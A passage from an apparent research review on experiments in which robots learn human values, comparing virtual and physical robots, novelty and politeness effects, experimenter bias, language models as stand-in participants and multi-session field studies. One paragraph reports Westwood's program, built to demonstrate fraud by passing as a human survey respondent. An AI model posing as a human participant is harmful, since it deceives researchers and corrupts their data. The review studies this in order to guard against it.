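Yuan and colleagues used simulated robots, as did Mirenzi and Admoni, while Merker and colleagues used a real robot arm. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined studies that compared a physical robot with a version on a screen or in virtual reality. They found no significant differences in how humanlike the robot seemed, how strongly people felt its social presence, or how engaged they were, and concluded that simulated robots are viable alternatives to physical ones.

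The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two are equivalent. For engagement, the 95% interval around the average correlation ran from −0.42 to 0.04, and the lower end corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Results also varied between studies more than chance would explain. Esterwood and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis found an advantage for physical robots on objective measures, though not on ratings. This calls for caution here because recovery is much closer to an objective measure than to a rating.

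*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can reach the same score in different ways. In the experiment, 28 people protected computer servers from hackers and overheating, with patrol robots to warn them. Half worked in two university buildings and half in an on-screen copy of the buildings. Performance, trust and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 14 people in each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about $d$ = 1.1 or larger. In the last of three trials, people in the real buildings reported more physical demand and less mental demand than people at the screen.

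In interviews and comments during the task, people in the real buildings mostly described staying in the monitoring room and treating the robots as tools, "more like glorified security cameras". People who did the task on a screen more often patrolled, and they spoke of the robots as assistants or teammates. The two researchers who analysed these comments knew which group each person belonged to, so their expectations may have exaggerated the difference.

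If the contrast is real, it matters a lot for value learning. Walking between buildings is tiring, while moving an avatar only takes time. A learner that watched the same person in both settings could infer two different sets of weights, even if the person scored equally well in each. An experiment on a screen would then recover the values people have when the task isn't tiring.

People may also trust a robot less in person. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), a robot guided people through a task with real wires and a lamp. Its helpfulness ratings were similar to those in an earlier online study (4.60 against 4.21), but its ratings for trustworthiness and competence were lower (4.87 against 5.74, p = 0.037). Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so differences between the groups may explain the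 lower ratings.

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) comes closest to testing whether words affect people differently with virtual and physical robots. The researchers introduced a robot to participants in ways that suggested it had more or less of a mind. The introduction changed how people perceived a virtual robot but had no detectable effect with a physical one. Explanations might likewise have more influence in a browser game, where people have little other information, and online studies would then overestimate their benefit. But an introduction differs from a report of the robot's weights, and the researchers warn that detecting a small effect with the physical robot could take more than 200 people.

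### Simple tasks with little at stake

In the scout game, the commander and the robots knew the same four goals. In a real building, the person in charge may reject the direct route because it is noisy. A robot with no feature for noise would infer that the person cares less about time, and might report that it gives saving time only 10% of the weight. The person can see that this is wrong, but can correct it only by accepting noisy routes. When Huang and colleagues tested a learner that could not perceive shape, letting teachers see its mistake made the learning worse. If people could reply "that route is too loud" and the robot could add the missing feature, explanations might help more than they do in the laboratory.

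Weighted sums cause a similar problem. Suppose a commander wants two suspicious objects checked in any building, however long it takes, but cares little about further checks. In a building with two objects, the commander would teach like someone who puts safety first, and in a building with ten, like someone in a hurry. A message such as "I give 60% of the weight to safety checks" would seem right in the first building and wrong in the second, and the commander might keep correcting it back and forth. Four fixed weights cover only the special case in which values stay the same over time and across contexts. McKinlay and colleagues, who define alignment as an ongoing process, found that how values change and depend on context is a recurring theme in alignment research.

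Short sessions could make explanations look more valuable than they are. If a silent robot removes 10% of its remaining error in each round and a robot that explains itself removes 15%, they have 35% and 20% of the error left after 10 rounds. After 40 rounds they have 1.5% and 0.2% left, a difference too small to notice. The scout game does not fit this pattern, because the robots that gave no explanations levelled off at a lower score and stayed there. Longer use also brings new tasks and other teachers, so people lose track of what the robot knows. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, that was when the robot's statements helped.

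The scouts were certain to reach their destination, and participants lost nothing if a scout ignored a bomb. A commander whose colleagues are inside the building might read explanations that a student would skim, which would make the explanations more useful. Or the commander might study each route so closely that the explanation adds nothing. The commander might also reject anything that looks risky, and a robot that gets the same answer to most of its proposals can learn little from them, with or without explanations. Researchers can't put participants in danger, but they can pay a random half a much larger bonus and see whether explanations then help more or less.

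### Novelty and the wish to please

Most participants have never taught a robot before. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately and fewer stayed active throughout the break. The paper suggests that their curiosity had worn off, or that people are more polite to a stranger than to someone they know.

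If someone accepts a route because rejecting it feels rude, the robot mistakenly treats the answer as evidence about their values. A single-session study might therefore underestimate how well robots learn in the long run, if people become less polite to them over time. It might also overestimate how much explanations help, if people read the early messages with interest but ignore later ones.

People can get used to a robot fairly quickly. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) reports that after about 30 minutes of working beside a robot, novices hesitated less and moved at the same time as the robot more often. All of them had a background in science or engineering, and the robot never failed. The average scout game lasted about 30 minutes or less, so much of the teaching may have happened while people were still adjusting. As novelty wears off, some ratings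 can worsen while others improve. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people found the robots less warm as the experiment went on, but also felt less discomfort.

Participants also tend to do what they think the researcher wants, as Martin Orne argued in 1962. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a preliminary study that used this tendency on purpose. The researchers asked people to keep a robot from falling off a table, expecting that the wish to perform well would get them to touch it. A participant who wants to please can raise a satisfaction rating by clicking a higher number, but can raise recovery only by trying harder and giving better answers.

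*Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) lists instructions and practice among the things that influence how people behave in robot studies. Either can shrink the measured benefit of explanations, just as questions about the robot's weights can. A practice round could do so by teaching everyone to look for the robot's priorities.

Another risk is that an experimenter in the room who knows a participant is in the explanation condition may unintentionally be more encouraging. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) compared a human experimenter with a robot one in an exercise session and found no significant difference in participants' ratings. This finding does not show what happens when an experimenter knows the condition and hopes for a particular result. Most of the risk can be removed by using recorded instructions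 and software that reveals the condition only on the participant's screen.

Researchers can also measure how much participants' wish to please them affects the results. They can randomly divide participants into three equal groups and tell one group that they expect explanations to help, another that they expect explanations to get in the way, and the third nothing. If explanations help about equally in all three groups, the benefit probably did not come from participants' guesses about the hypothesis.

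### Language models as simulated participants

If a program can pass as a survey participant, researchers could also choose to use it in place of one. Westwood built his to demonstrate fraud, but his tests also show how such a stand-in differs from a person. It kept to its role well, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when it played people with postgraduate degrees and 30.0% when it played people who had not finished high school. Its answers to a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking were almost perfectly consistent, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. On another, about the desire for chaos, it never agreed with two of the statements, whoever it was playing. Westwood was not trying to match the spread of answers in a real population, so a program designed for that might do better.

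In a teaching experiment, a participant simulated by a language model would make the robot learn too quickly in every condition if it were too consistent. If it guessed the hypothesis, it could produce the benefit the researchers are looking for. Results from language models should therefore not count as evidence that explanations help people or be used to choose the effect size for a study.

Simulated sessions are useful for piloting. A few hundred can expose software bugs, ambiguous messages and mistakes in the analysis code. They can also help check whether a placebic message reveals the robot's weights, because if a language model can guess the weights from it, some people probably can too. Pilots with human participants are still necessary to measure how long a round takes and how much scores vary.

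To justify using language models for more than this, researchers would have to run the same explanation conditions with models and with people, and show that the models predict both the average scores and the difference between conditions. They should use new messages and unpublished results, since the old ones may be in a model's training data.

### Studies over several sessions and in the field

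*Long-term interactions with social robots* (2025), a review, found that many long-term studies take place in real-world settings but few in workplaces, where a robot that learns its team's priorities would be most useful. Other recent work covers parts of the problem. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one person ran 11 kilometres over five sessions with a robot that set the pace. His ratings of its helpfulness and his trust in it stayed roughly stable, but his rating of "fun" dipped after the first session. Li, Jiao and colleagues developed a robot planner that learns household preferences from instructions and from the adjustments people make in daily life, and tested its plans on a benchmark of household activities (*In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, 2025).

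None of these studies measured how well a robot learned a person's values under different explanation conditions. Participants in the scout game and the table-setting experiment each taught for less than two hours.

A field study would also need to measure more than opinions. In *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect*, researchers placed a wine-recommending robot in a small supermarket. Many of the people who used it had no intention of buying wine, and their behaviour suggested a very different assessment of the robot than the surveys did. A team's ratings of a search robot could be just as misleading.

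Researchers could randomly assign some search teams a robot that states its main weight and others a robot that gives a placebic message, and have the teams use them for two months. Every week, each person in charge would choose between a few pairs of new plans without the robot present, and the researchers would check how many of those choices the robot's current weights predict. The first week's results would show whether the laboratory result holds with real teams, and the last week's would show whether the robots that give placebic messages had caught up.
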